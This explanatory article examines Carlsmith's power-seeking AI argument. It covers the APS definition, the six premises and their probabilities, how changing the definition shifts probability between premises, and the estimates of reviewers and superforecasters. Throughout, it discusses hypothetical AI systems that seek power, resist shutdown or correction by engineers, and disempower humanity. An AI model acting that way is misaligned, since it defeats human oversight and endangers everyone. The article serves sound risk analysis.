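# How the definition of advanced, planning, strategically aware AI shapes estimates of AI risk

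## Which AI systems is the power-seeking argument about?

The power-seeking argument is one of the main arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Its premises are that people will build AI systems that pursue objectives, that some of those objectives will differ from what the builders intended, and that power helps with almost any objective. The conclusion is that a capable system with the wrong objectives has a reason to take power from people and keep it, and that if enough such systems succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

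The central idea of the power-seeking argument appears in papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), turned it into six premises and assigned a probability to each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and later cut it to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press). Critics still work from his premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats them as a leading formulation of the argument, then tries to rebut it.

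Carlsmith restricted the argument to systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). This excludes systems such as spam filters, which can fail badly without raising fears of a takeover. Every probability he gave depends on what counts as an APS system, so a reader who changes the definition also has to reconsider the probabilities.

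### The six premises

The table paraphrases the premises, which all concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith picked that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. The names of the last three premises come from Thorstad.

| Premise | Claim | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
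| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed APS systems meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
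| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each percentage in the third column is conditional on the premises above it being true. The 80% for the incentives premise is the chance that strong incentives exist if APS systems have become feasible. Carlsmith put the chance of feasibility at 65%, so the chance of both is 65% of 80%, or 52%. Multiplying by the remaining percentages, starting with the one for the alignment-difficulty premise, gives a chance of about 5% that all the premises are true.

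An appendix to the report, in which Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and left incentives out, shows how much the conditioning matters. His probability for alignment difficulty fell from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy. He gave 20% to the remaining premise, that such systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale, and again arrived at about 5%. Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims. This makes them easier to discuss one at a time, but their probabilities would multiply to the same total only if the premises were independent, which they plainly are not.

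Carlsmith argued for some of his estimates much more fully than others. He based the timelines premise on investigations at Open Philanthropy, expert opinion and his own sense of where AI was going, and told readers with other forecasts to use their own figure. For the incentives premise, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for much of what people want AI to do. The 20% chance he gave to this premise being false mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, will do those tasks instead.

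Carlsmith said he was unsure how difficult alignment would be. He thought it would be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power in an unintended way under any physically possible circumstances. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet, and building one that behaves well in those might be much easier. His next two figures reflect some hope that people would react in time. He expected a good number of warning incidents before any trillion-dollar failure, and he noted that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of all humanity being disempowered. He admitted having given little thought to the last premise.

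He also described his overall estimate as unstable. Using low-end and high-end values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives only a lower bound, because systems that don't meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for these cases and for others in which one of the premises is false.

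In a March 2022 talk at Harvard, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith said he had raised his estimate to above 10%, especially because of changes to premises 2 to 5. A May 2022 note in the report gives the same figure. He had not settled on new probabilities for the individual premises, so people still use the 2021 values. He also suspected that splitting the argument into premises may lower the estimate, because someone reluctant to be confident in any single premise reduces the total a little at each step, and the number of steps is partly arbitrary.

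Carlsmith gave a further reason in a later essay. Dividing his 5% by the 65% he had put on such systems being feasible gives a risk of about 8% once they exist. His estimates therefore implied that if he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% sure that things would turn out all right. On reflection, he did not expect to feel that sure.

### Power, and why a system would seek it

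Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. This includes money, computing power, energy, infrastructure, skilled labour, social influence and staying switched on. Another way to think of power is as having options. The more outcomes an agent can bring about, the more likely they are to include one it prefers.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek power as a means to those goals, because power is useful for so many of them. Carlsmith gives an example from OpenAI, whose researchers had two teams of simulated agents play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because the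 team that controlled them tended to win.

How much the instrumental convergence claim proves depends on how it is stated. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, take it to mean that acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown would be useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bostrom goes further and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things. Thorstad objects to this inference. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The power-seeking argument needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

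Carlsmith's version of the argument is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers APS systems that plan in pursuit of faulty objectives. He holds that such systems will by default seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He calls this an empirical claim and describes a system that would be an exception. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid and has picked up a faulty objective, so that in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. This is harmful, but the AI might never consider seeking power, for example by breaking into other computers to improve its calculations or by stopping the engineers who come to correct it.

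The argument focuses on power-seeking rather than other accidents because a system that seeks power works against the people trying to contain it. Damage from a plane crash stays in one place, and nuclear contamination can spread but does not actively resist being cleaned up. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how a failure without such resistance could reach existential scale, because people would notice and correct it. His three conditions identify the systems for which power-seeking failure is a serious possibility. None of the conditions mentions bad objectives, so a perfectly obedient system can be an APS system. Premises 3 and 4 address whether APS systems will turn out to be obedient.

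### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuading or manipulating people, and business, military and political strategy.

The words "some set" make the condition easier to meet, since a system could qualify by beating every human hacker even if it were useless at chemistry. Carlsmith says he does not require "human-level AI", "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), terms that usually suggest broad competence. But the system must outperform "the best humans", so matching a competent professional is not enough. The tasks must also be ones that bring power. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the world's leading players of the board game Go, but being unbeatable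 at Go brings little power.

The system should also be enough to automate the tasks almost fully, a requirement that is easy to overlook because it isn't in the one-line definition. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together. A program that doubles a research team's speed but leaves the team to choose the questions and interpret the results does not meet this requirement, even if it is superhuman at its own part of the job.

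The advanced capability condition is meant to exclude systems that could not plausibly contribute to disempowering humanity, since their attempts to gain power would be only a nuisance. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low. He treated advanced capability as something a dangerous system needs, and accepted that some systems which have it would pose little threat, alone or even together. He knew of no threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. For a sharper line, he preferred a much higher threshold, at machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help.

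Not all readers have taken the bar to be low. *AI probability trees*, a commentary on the premises, treats an APS system as much more advanced than the AGI in a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and so finds the two hard to compare. Carlsmith had cited Metaculus forecasts as evidence on timelines, along with a model of when "transformative" AI would arrive and a survey about machines that outdo workers at every task. Each of these sources defines its milestone differently, and none uses the APS definition, so the 65% already depends on a judgement about how those milestones relate to APS systems.

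### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The standard example is human planning, as when someone in New York decides to go to San Francisco, works out how, books a flight and takes it. Carlsmith's other examples are a person who reasons about the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down, and an engineer designing a component for a particle collider. Each person has a model of which actions lead to which results, and uses it to choose actions whose results score well by some standard. By contrast, pulling a hand off a hot stove looks more like a reflex than a plan.

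Whether people really think this way is disputable, and Carlsmith does not try to settle it. An AI system meets the condition if it does something close enough that we can predict its behaviour as if it did think this way, whatever algorithm it runs. We already predict the traveller's behaviour like this: we expect her to set an alarm for the morning of the flight because we attribute to her a goal and a picture of how airports work.

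This standard leaves a good deal open, and the report contains a long list of things that a planner need not have. Several of them are features that people tend to associate with dangerous AI:

- The system need not contain an explicit objective function, a formula that assigns a score to outcomes.
- It need not maximise expected utility, that is, choose whatever does best on average once the value of each outcome is weighted by its probability.
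- Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances.
- It need not plan all the time. A system that plans only after someone hands it a task, and has no goals between tasks, still counts.
- It need not be able to modify itself or to go on learning after training.
- It need not act directly on the world. A system that can only answer questions may qualify.

The definition also doesn't require that planning be easy to detect from outside. Rohin Shah, summarising the report in the Alignment Newsletter, called the definition very broad and warned that it lacks many of the connotations of the word "agent". Some later versions of the argument are narrower. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the claim that people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Carlsmith thinks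 long-term objectives make a system more dangerous because they leave more time to gain and use power, but his definition also includes systems that plan only five minutes ahead.

Carlsmith's report counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game such as chess or an Atari title and uses it to plan its moves, as an agentic planner. Other examples are AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero and, as far as Carlsmith understood them, various self-driving cars. Thermostats do not qualify, although people say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, and neither do forest fires, balls rolling downhill or robots that twitch at random. All of these have effects, some quite reliably, but none produces them through anything much like a plan.

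Carlsmith left two cases undecided. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play. But he could not say whether it does anything close enough to representing the distant consequences of its actions and acting on them. A neural network could conceivably have learned good habits for each situation without looking ahead. The other case was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned to predict text written by people. Such a model might do something like planning as it composes an answer, but its output may not show whether it does.

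According to the report, producing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a GPT-3-like system an agentic planner. The system would have to produce the plan in order to choose outputs or actions that promote an objective of its own. People disagree about how to apply this distinction to particular systems.

### Strategic awareness

A planning system is strategically aware if the models it plans with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" of gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith offers two test questions: what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware system's models would let it answer such questions about as well as people can.

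To count as strategically aware, a system must be able to answer these questions and must also use the same models when it makes plans. GPT-3, for example, was trained on a large part of the internet and may well have absorbed what people have written about computing power and off switches. If that knowledge plays no part in how it chooses what to do, it lacks strategic awareness in this sense, however well it can describe the subject. As with planning, the test is whether one can predict the system's behaviour as if it used such models. The system does not need a literal inner monologue that uses the word "I", as the questions do.

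AlphaGo plans very well within Go, but it is not strategically aware, because its models cover only the game. They don't represent the computers it runs on or the people who might switch those computers off, so it cannot take either into account. The same is true of MuZero, whose learned models cover only the game it is playing. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars also lack strategic awareness, though he had not looked into them closely. As he understood it, they combined map-like route planning with short-term predictions of what other road users would do, and neither is broad enough to be relevant to the test questions. The test does not apply to a thermostat, which does not plan, because he defines strategic awareness only for systems that do.

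In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith explained the purpose of the three conditions. Advanced capability makes a system powerful enough to be dangerous if it goes wrong. Planning and strategic awareness are included because the reasoning about power cannot start without them. The grid controller, for example, needs both to notice that power would help and to act on it. If it plans but knows only about voltages and power lines, it cannot see that more computing power might help it supply town A, so that possibility has no influence on what it does. If it knows a great deal about computers and engineers but makes no plans, it does not act on that knowledge.

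These two conditions therefore help determine whether anyone will want to build APS systems, and they are also the reason to fear the ones that exist. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* divides the premises in the same way. Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that transformative AI will be agentic and strategically aware, and premises 3 to 6 amount to the claim that such systems will disempower humanity.

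### What the definition leaves to the reader

Carlsmith acknowledged that much of this is imprecise and encouraged others to sharpen it. Anyone who assigns their own probabilities to the premises has to make several choices that he left open.

The definition doesn't settle how much superiority counts as advanced capability. It gives no minimum size for the set of tasks and no unit for "significant power". The phrase "today's world" is also unclear, since a reader in 2026 has to decide whether "today" still means 2021. The year matters because, as Carlsmith pointed out, which skills bring power can change quickly as technology and society change. If cheap AI makes hackers plentiful and defences strong, for example, outdoing the best human hackers may no longer bring much power.

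Planning and awareness both come in degrees, and the report sets no threshold for either. It doesn't specify how often predictions based on a system's goals and world-models must be right for the system to be close enough to the human case. Nor does it specify how large a share of inputs a system must plan on if it handles the rest by something like habit. The report measures awareness against what people can do, but people differ enormously in how well they could say what would follow from an attempt to avoid shutdown.

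Whether an AI counts as an APS system also depends on what is treated as one system. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts what each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further programs. No single program is trying to make the company rich within the law, but the combination is, and by his definition it can be an agentic planner with strategic awareness. Examining the programs one by one would therefore reveal no APS system, even though the company's software as a whole may be one.

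The definitional choice that most worried Carlsmith was how strong the planning and awareness have to be. He tried to frame both conditions so that a system should be expected to seek power by default if it is planning in pursuit of a faulty objective, power would promote that objective, and the system's models put it in a position to recognise this. He conceded that this prediction may not hold for weak enough versions of the two concepts. He also thought someone could slide between weaker and stronger versions within a single argument, for instance by using a weak sense of "planning" when asking whether planners will exist and a strong one when asking what they will do.

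## How does a stricter or looser definition move probability between the premises?

If someone changes their definition of an APS system but not their beliefs about what AI will do to the world, their probabilities for the individual premises should change, sometimes by a lot, while their overall estimate of the risk should change much less. So two forecasters who give different figures for the alignment-difficulty premise may disagree about AI, or they may only be using "APS system" to mean different sets of systems.

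### Nested definitions

Any system that meets a strict definition also meets a looser one. For example, a strict definition might require a system to outperform the best humans at hacking, persuasion and military strategy, while a loose one requires only one of the three. The timelines premise, that engineers can build such a system by 2070, is therefore at least as probable under the loose definition. It will usually be more probable, since engineers might be able to meet the loose definition by 2070 but not the strict one.

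How a looser definition affects the later premises depends on which systems can cause a catastrophe. If only systems that meet the strict definition can, loosening it adds futures in which the timelines premise is true but adds no catastrophes. The average risk across all futures in which that premise is true therefore falls, while the total risk stays the same. Similarly, a coastal town is more likely to have a storm next year than a hurricane. If only hurricanes destroy houses there, the chance of losing a house is lower given a storm than given a hurricane, but the overall chance of losing a house next year is the same whether the forecaster starts from storms or from hurricanes.

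Write P(strict) for the chance that strict systems become feasible, P(loose) for the chance that loose ones do, and a vertical bar for "given that". If every catastrophe requires a strict system, then:

P(catastrophe | loose) = P(catastrophe | strict) × P(strict) ÷ P(loose)

If systems that meet the looser definition are twice as likely to become feasible as systems that meet the stricter one, the risk given feasibility halves and the total risk stays the same.

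Now suppose that some systems that meet only the loose definition can also cause a catastrophe. The product of the strict premises does not count catastrophes caused by these systems (the excluded cases). The total risk under the loose definition is therefore higher by exactly the probability of the excluded cases, and the change of definition gives no other reason to revise the total.

All of this assumes that one definition contains the other, which is often not true of rival definitions. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel's review of the report, proposes a definition that is looser than Carlsmith's about planning and stricter about power, so each admits systems that the other excludes. In such cases, the arithmetic doesn't determine which definition makes the timelines premise more probable.

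### A worked example

The following example is constructed. It takes Carlsmith's six probabilities as the strict reading and adds invented figures for a looser one. By 2070, the future takes one of three forms:

| What is feasible by 2070 | Chance | Timelines premise, strict reading | Timelines premise, loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualifying system | 10% | False | False |
| Loose systems only | 25% | False | True |
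| Strict systems as well | 65% | True | True |

The timelines premise has a probability of 65% on the strict reading and 90% on the loose one. Suppose also that companies have strong incentives to build loose systems wherever these are feasible, and that only strict systems are dangerous. The premises then come out as follows:

| Premise | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 90% |
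| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | about 23% |
| 4. Power-seeking | 65% | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5.1% | about 5.1% |

On the strict definition, the first three premises are all true in 65% × 80% × 40% = 20.8% of futures. Assuming the loose definition adds no dangerous systems, they are still all true in 20.8% of futures. But the first two premises are now true in 90% of futures instead of 52%, so the probability of premise 3 given the first two falls from 40% to 20.8% / 90%, or about 23%.

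In this example, one forecaster gives 40% for alignment difficulty and another gives 23%, even though they agree about everything that will happen. Their estimates differ because the second forecaster uses a looser definition, not because they disagree about a technical question. The second forecaster is averaging over a larger group of futures, many of which contain nothing worse than systems that barely qualify.

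When a looser definition raises the first probability, it is easy to leave the others unchanged by mistake. With timelines at 90% and everything else at the strict values, the total is about 7.1%. The two extra percentage points come from assigning futures where AI meets only the looser definition the same risk as futures where it meets the strict one, not from anyone's beliefs about AI. Raising incentives to 100% as well, while keeping alignment difficulty at 40%, brings the total to about 8.9%.

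The mistake can also make AI look safer. Someone who starts from the loose figures, adopts the strict definition and lowers only the timelines premise, from 90% to 65%, gets a risk estimate of about 3.7%. This is too low because they removed the harmless futures from the first premise but kept the alignment figure that was low because of them.

Carlsmith warned of a closely related problem with his own method: people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are. Changing the definition makes this harder still, because it changes what they have to imagine. On the strict reading, someone judging alignment difficulty should picture a world where people can build very capable planners and badly want them. On the loose reading, they should mostly picture the same world but also allow for one where the best available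 systems are much weaker.

### Adding the excluded cases

The example so far has assumed that systems meeting only the loose definition are harmless. Suppose instead that they have a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the 25% of futures where they are the only such systems. This adds 25% × 2%, or half a percentage point, and raises the total to about 5.6%. The strict product remains at 5.1% however carefully someone estimates each premise, because the strict definition excludes these futures at the first step. The loose definition includes them, so if premises 4 to 6 keep their values, the probability of alignment difficulty rises from about 23% to about 25%.

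The strict definition can also exclude risky cases in futures where systems that meet it are feasible. In the example, 13% of futures (20% of 65%) have feasible strict systems but no strong incentive to build them. Carlsmith expects non-APS systems to be "basically the only game in town" in such futures. If those systems carried the same 2% risk, the total would rise by another quarter of a percentage point, to about 5.9%.

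Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his own 5%, and only part of that is for power-seeking by systems outside the definition. Developers might also deploy a dangerous APS system unintentionally, even though it did not look attractive to deploy, or build one without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity. These systems already meet the definition, so loosening it would not bring either case into the product of the six premises' probabilities. He also leaves out catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving the wrong people power. A forecaster whose total is higher than that product may have any of these scenarios in mind.

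### Where the fall can land

The worked example applied the whole reduction to alignment difficulty, but the total would be the same if the reduction fell anywhere after the timelines premise. If alignment difficulty stayed at 40%, the total would still be 5.1% with power-seeking at about 38% instead of 65%, or with disempowerment at about 23% instead of 40%.

Which premise a looser definition should make less probable depends on which condition is loosened. A weaker requirement for planning or awareness lets in systems with little tendency to seek power. Harmless versions of these are fairly easy to build, so the probability of the alignment difficulty premise should fall. A weaker requirement for capability lets in systems that may have faulty objectives, and may even try to gain power, but cannot do much with it. These systems are no easier to align in principle, but they are less likely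 to cause a trillion dollars of damage and even less likely to disempower everyone, so the probability of premise 4 or 5 should fall instead.

Loosening the definition can raise or lower the probability of the incentives premise, within a limit. A strong incentive to build systems that meet the strict definition is also a strong incentive to build systems that meet the loose one, so loosening the definition can't lower the chance that the first two premises are both true. That chance was 52% on the strict reading, so with timelines at 90%, the probability of the incentives premise must be at least about 58%. The example sets it at 100%, the maximum.

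Alignment difficulty is harder to assess because it compares two tasks, building safe APS systems and building unsafe ones that look attractive. A looser definition also includes weaker systems. Someone reading the premise literally might then judge it false because almost anyone could build these weaker systems safely, even in a future where people deploy dangerous systems that meet the strict definition. The product of the premises' probabilities would then leave out catastrophes that the strict reading counted, so the estimate would fall although the danger had not changed. The example avoids this by treating the premise as true on the loose reading wherever it was true on the strict one. Someone making a real estimate could avoid it by comparing only systems that can do the same work.

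### Necessary, not sufficient

Carlsmith chose a loose definition by setting a low bar for advanced capability. Meeting that bar is necessary for danger but not sufficient, and he told readers to bear this in mind when assigning their overall probabilities. He also expected much of his discussion to apply to stronger systems.

If a threshold is necessary for danger, no system below it can cause the catastrophe, so the product of the premises' probabilities omits no risk from those systems. But many systems above it will be harmless, so the later premises need lower probabilities. If a threshold is sufficient for danger, every system above it is a serious threat once its objectives go wrong, so the later premises can have high probabilities. But some systems below it may be dangerous too, and the product omits the risk from them.

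A threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger would include every dangerous system and no harmless ones. Carlsmith doubts that such a threshold exists, and one reason to share that doubt is that the damage a system can do depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. A system that is better than any human hacker might be a grave threat to a world with poor computer security but only a nuisance to one with good security. A threshold based on abilities alone could not distinguish these two cases.

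He framed his conditions on planning and awareness so that power-seeking should follow by default from faulty objectives, which brings them closer to being sufficient for the tendency that worried him. His definition is therefore loose about capability and somewhat stricter about planning and awareness. If so, the systems it excludes will mostly be highly capable ones that fall short on planning or awareness. He seems to have thought these a small part of the danger, since he would feel "a *lot* less worried" for at least the next half-century if he learned that any of his premises was false.

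Carlsmith let readers replace both the probability and the milestone in the timelines premise. A reader who thinks APS systems are 80% likely by 2070 can replace 65% with 80% and perhaps keep the other figures. But replacing APS systems with a different milestone, such as machines that can do every job, changes what all the later premises are about, so each of them needs a new probability.

In a footnote, he accepted that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, though a single person can keep one interpretation fixed throughout. He thought the overall probability that humanity is permanently disempowered by 2070 was less ambiguous. So people's overall probabilities are safer to compare than their probabilities for individual premises, even though the premises were meant to help people find out where they disagree.

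### What happened when Carlsmith dropped a premise

Carlsmith's alignment figure fell from 40% to 35% when he left out the incentives premise in his appendix, which is a small check on this reasoning. He kept the same definition of an APS system, but removing a premise, like loosening the definition, widens the group of futures that the alignment question covers.

If 80% of the futures with feasible APS systems have strong incentives, and the probability of alignment difficulty is 40% in those futures and 35% on average, then it must be 15% in the rest. This large gap lowers the average by only five points because the futures without strong incentives are a small minority. A looser definition that admitted a larger group of relatively safe futures would lower the average further.

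Carlsmith tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the different versions, but a small discrepancy remains. Every future in which all six premises are true is also one in which the three shorter premises are true, so the shorter version should give a total at least as high. Instead, 65% × 35% × 20% is about 4.6%, half a percentage point below the 5.1% from the longer version. The 20% would have to be about 23% to close the gap. He rounded both totals to about 5% and regarded differences of this size as noise, so his conclusion is unaffected. But the discrepancy shows how easily even a careful person can give inconsistent estimates when the set of futures a probability is conditioned on changes.

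He also rewrote both versions as arguments that things will be fine, with a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, and again put the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe at about 95%. He did not expect these exercises to remove much bias, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### The reviewers' probabilities

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of the report and give their own probabilities for the six premises. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, set out the three-part definition of an APS system and asked for comments or objections before asking for probabilities. It described the claims as imprecise and asked only for "a loose sense" of how likely each reviewer found them.

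Twelve of the reviewers made their comments and forecasts public. Ten gave figures for both timelines and alignment difficulty in the requested form, and the table lists these ten in order of their timelines figures. Some reviewers did not calculate the overall figure from the premises.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
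|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
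| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

Suppose these people shared the same beliefs about AI and differed only in how they read the definition. Those who read it loosely would give higher probabilities for timelines and lower ones for at least some of the later premises, probably including alignment difficulty. Those who read it strictly would do the reverse. Across the group, estimates for timelines and alignment difficulty would then tend to be negatively correlated.

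In the table they rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two sets of numbers rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 means no such relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. Without Thorstad, whose 0.1% for alignment difficulty is far below anyone else's, the correlation is about 0.9. But removing a case that doesn't fit after seeing the results tends to make a pattern look stronger, so 0.5 is the fairer figure. With only ten people, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.5, in either direction, about one time in eight.

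A better test uses the probability that the first two premises are both true, because loosening the definition cannot lower it. Multiplying each reviewer's timelines and incentives estimates gives 8% for Wallace, 15% for Thorstad and 69% for Kokotajlo. Across all ten reviewers, the correlation between these products and their estimates of alignment difficulty is about 0.8.

So differences in how the reviewers read the definition cannot be the main reason their answers differ. They also brought different beliefs about AI, and several of those beliefs would move the probabilities of both premises in the same direction. Wallace, for instance, suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. On that view, such systems are a long way off, and their builders will know a good deal about controlling them by the time they arrive. Short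 timelines have the opposite effect, because they leave less time for alignment research. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030. Carlsmith, who considered a fifty-year period, counted its length as a reason for some hope.

Even so, each reviewer's alignment figure may well be lower than it would have been under a stricter definition, with differences in outlook between reviewers hiding the effect. Comparing reviewers can't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of their outlooks.

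The calculation leaves out the other two public reviewers. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave 85% for timelines and 95% for a version of alignment difficulty that did not assume strong incentives. These figures would have fitted the pattern. The other reviewer, an anonymous academic computer scientist, gave no figure for alignment difficulty.

### Reviewers who questioned the definition

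The anonymous computer scientist was hesitant about the definition of APS systems. The review appears to put the timelines premise above 99%, as one would expect from someone who reads the definition very loosely and thinks today's technology nearly meets it. The later estimates also fit that reading, at above 80% for power-seeking that causes high-impact damage but far below 1% for disempowerment. However, the wording of the first estimate could also mean 0.99%, which would reverse the interpretation, so this review is too unclear to count as a purely definitional shift, even though it is the best candidate among the reviews.

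Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much a system must understand to be strategically aware. His 20% for incentives, the lowest of any reviewer, could reflect a demanding reading of those terms, since people have less need for systems that plan in a very strong sense. A demanding reading does not explain his 0.1% for alignment difficulty, because by the arithmetic of nested definitions it should have raised that figure. He also asked for a more positive case for instrumental convergence, and he argues in a later paper that none of the leading defences establishes the claim in the strong form that the power-seeking argument requires. Someone who holds that view has little reason to expect APS systems to seek power, whatever the definition.

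Like Thorstad, the forecaster Lifland asked for a clearer account of strategic awareness, and the two gave similar figures for timelines. But Lifland gave 75% for alignment difficulty and 30% overall, a total more than a million times Thorstad's. Different readings of "strategic awareness" could not account for a gap that large.

Lifland's review gives a rough idea of how much multiplying the premises' probabilities may leave out. He thought the premises missed some scenarios, such as the deployment of systems that are not even superficially attractive to deploy. He put the probability of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at 35% to 40%, five to ten points above his figure for the six premises. That estimate includes catastrophes without power-seeking, so systems that narrowly miss the definition could account for only part of the difference. The gap is larger in Kokotajlo's figures. His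 six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall and said he distrusted arguments with many stages.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, about the same premises. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022, then discussed the questions as a team, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

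| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The strong positive correlation among the reviewers' answers does not appear in the separate answers from 2022. Twenty superforecasters gave figures for both timelines and alignment difficulty, and the correlation between the two is only about 0.1. Using the product of timelines and incentives raises it to about 0.2. The reviewers' backgrounds may therefore explain a lot of the difference. Many of them already worked on AI risk or had published on it, and such people may be more likely to hold a settled overall view that affects every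 answer. The superforecasters' figures don't show a definitional trade-off either, since that would have made the correlation negative.

Compared with Carlsmith, the 2023 group of superforecasters gave higher probabilities to the first three premises and lower ones to the last three. A looser reading of the definition would shift probability in this direction, but it could explain only part of the drop in premises 4 to 6. The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 20.8%. If they had shared his total and differed only in their reading of the definition, their figures for the last three would have multiplied to about 12%, half of his 24.7%. They multiply to 0.5%. The definition could therefore explain a factor of two, but not the remaining factor of about 25.

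Part of the gap between the superforecasters' estimate and Carlsmith's comes from the last premise, to which the superforecasters gave 40% and Carlsmith gave 95%. Whether the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe is mostly a question about values and has little to do with how well a system must plan to count as an APS system. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for each premise also exaggerates the gap, because the product need not equal the median of their overall estimates. Here the product is about 0.2%, while the group's overall figure was 1%.

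Good Judgment also asked this group about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which allows a rough comparison between two definitions. The May 2023 median was 80% for APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 and 40% for AGI existing by then. If the forecasters saw AGI as the stricter milestone, a lower probability for it makes sense, and the gap implies that they expected APS systems without AGI in about half of the futures that have APS systems. Some of the gap may also come from the wording, since one question was about feasibility and the other about existence.

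The risk figures also differ in the expected direction. Dividing the group's overall 1% by its 80% for timelines gives a risk of a little over 1% by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then. The group put the chance of extinction or a drastically reduced future through loss of control of AGI at 6%, given AGI by 2070. But that question ran until 2200, and the extra 130 years could explain the higher figure even if the definition had no effect.

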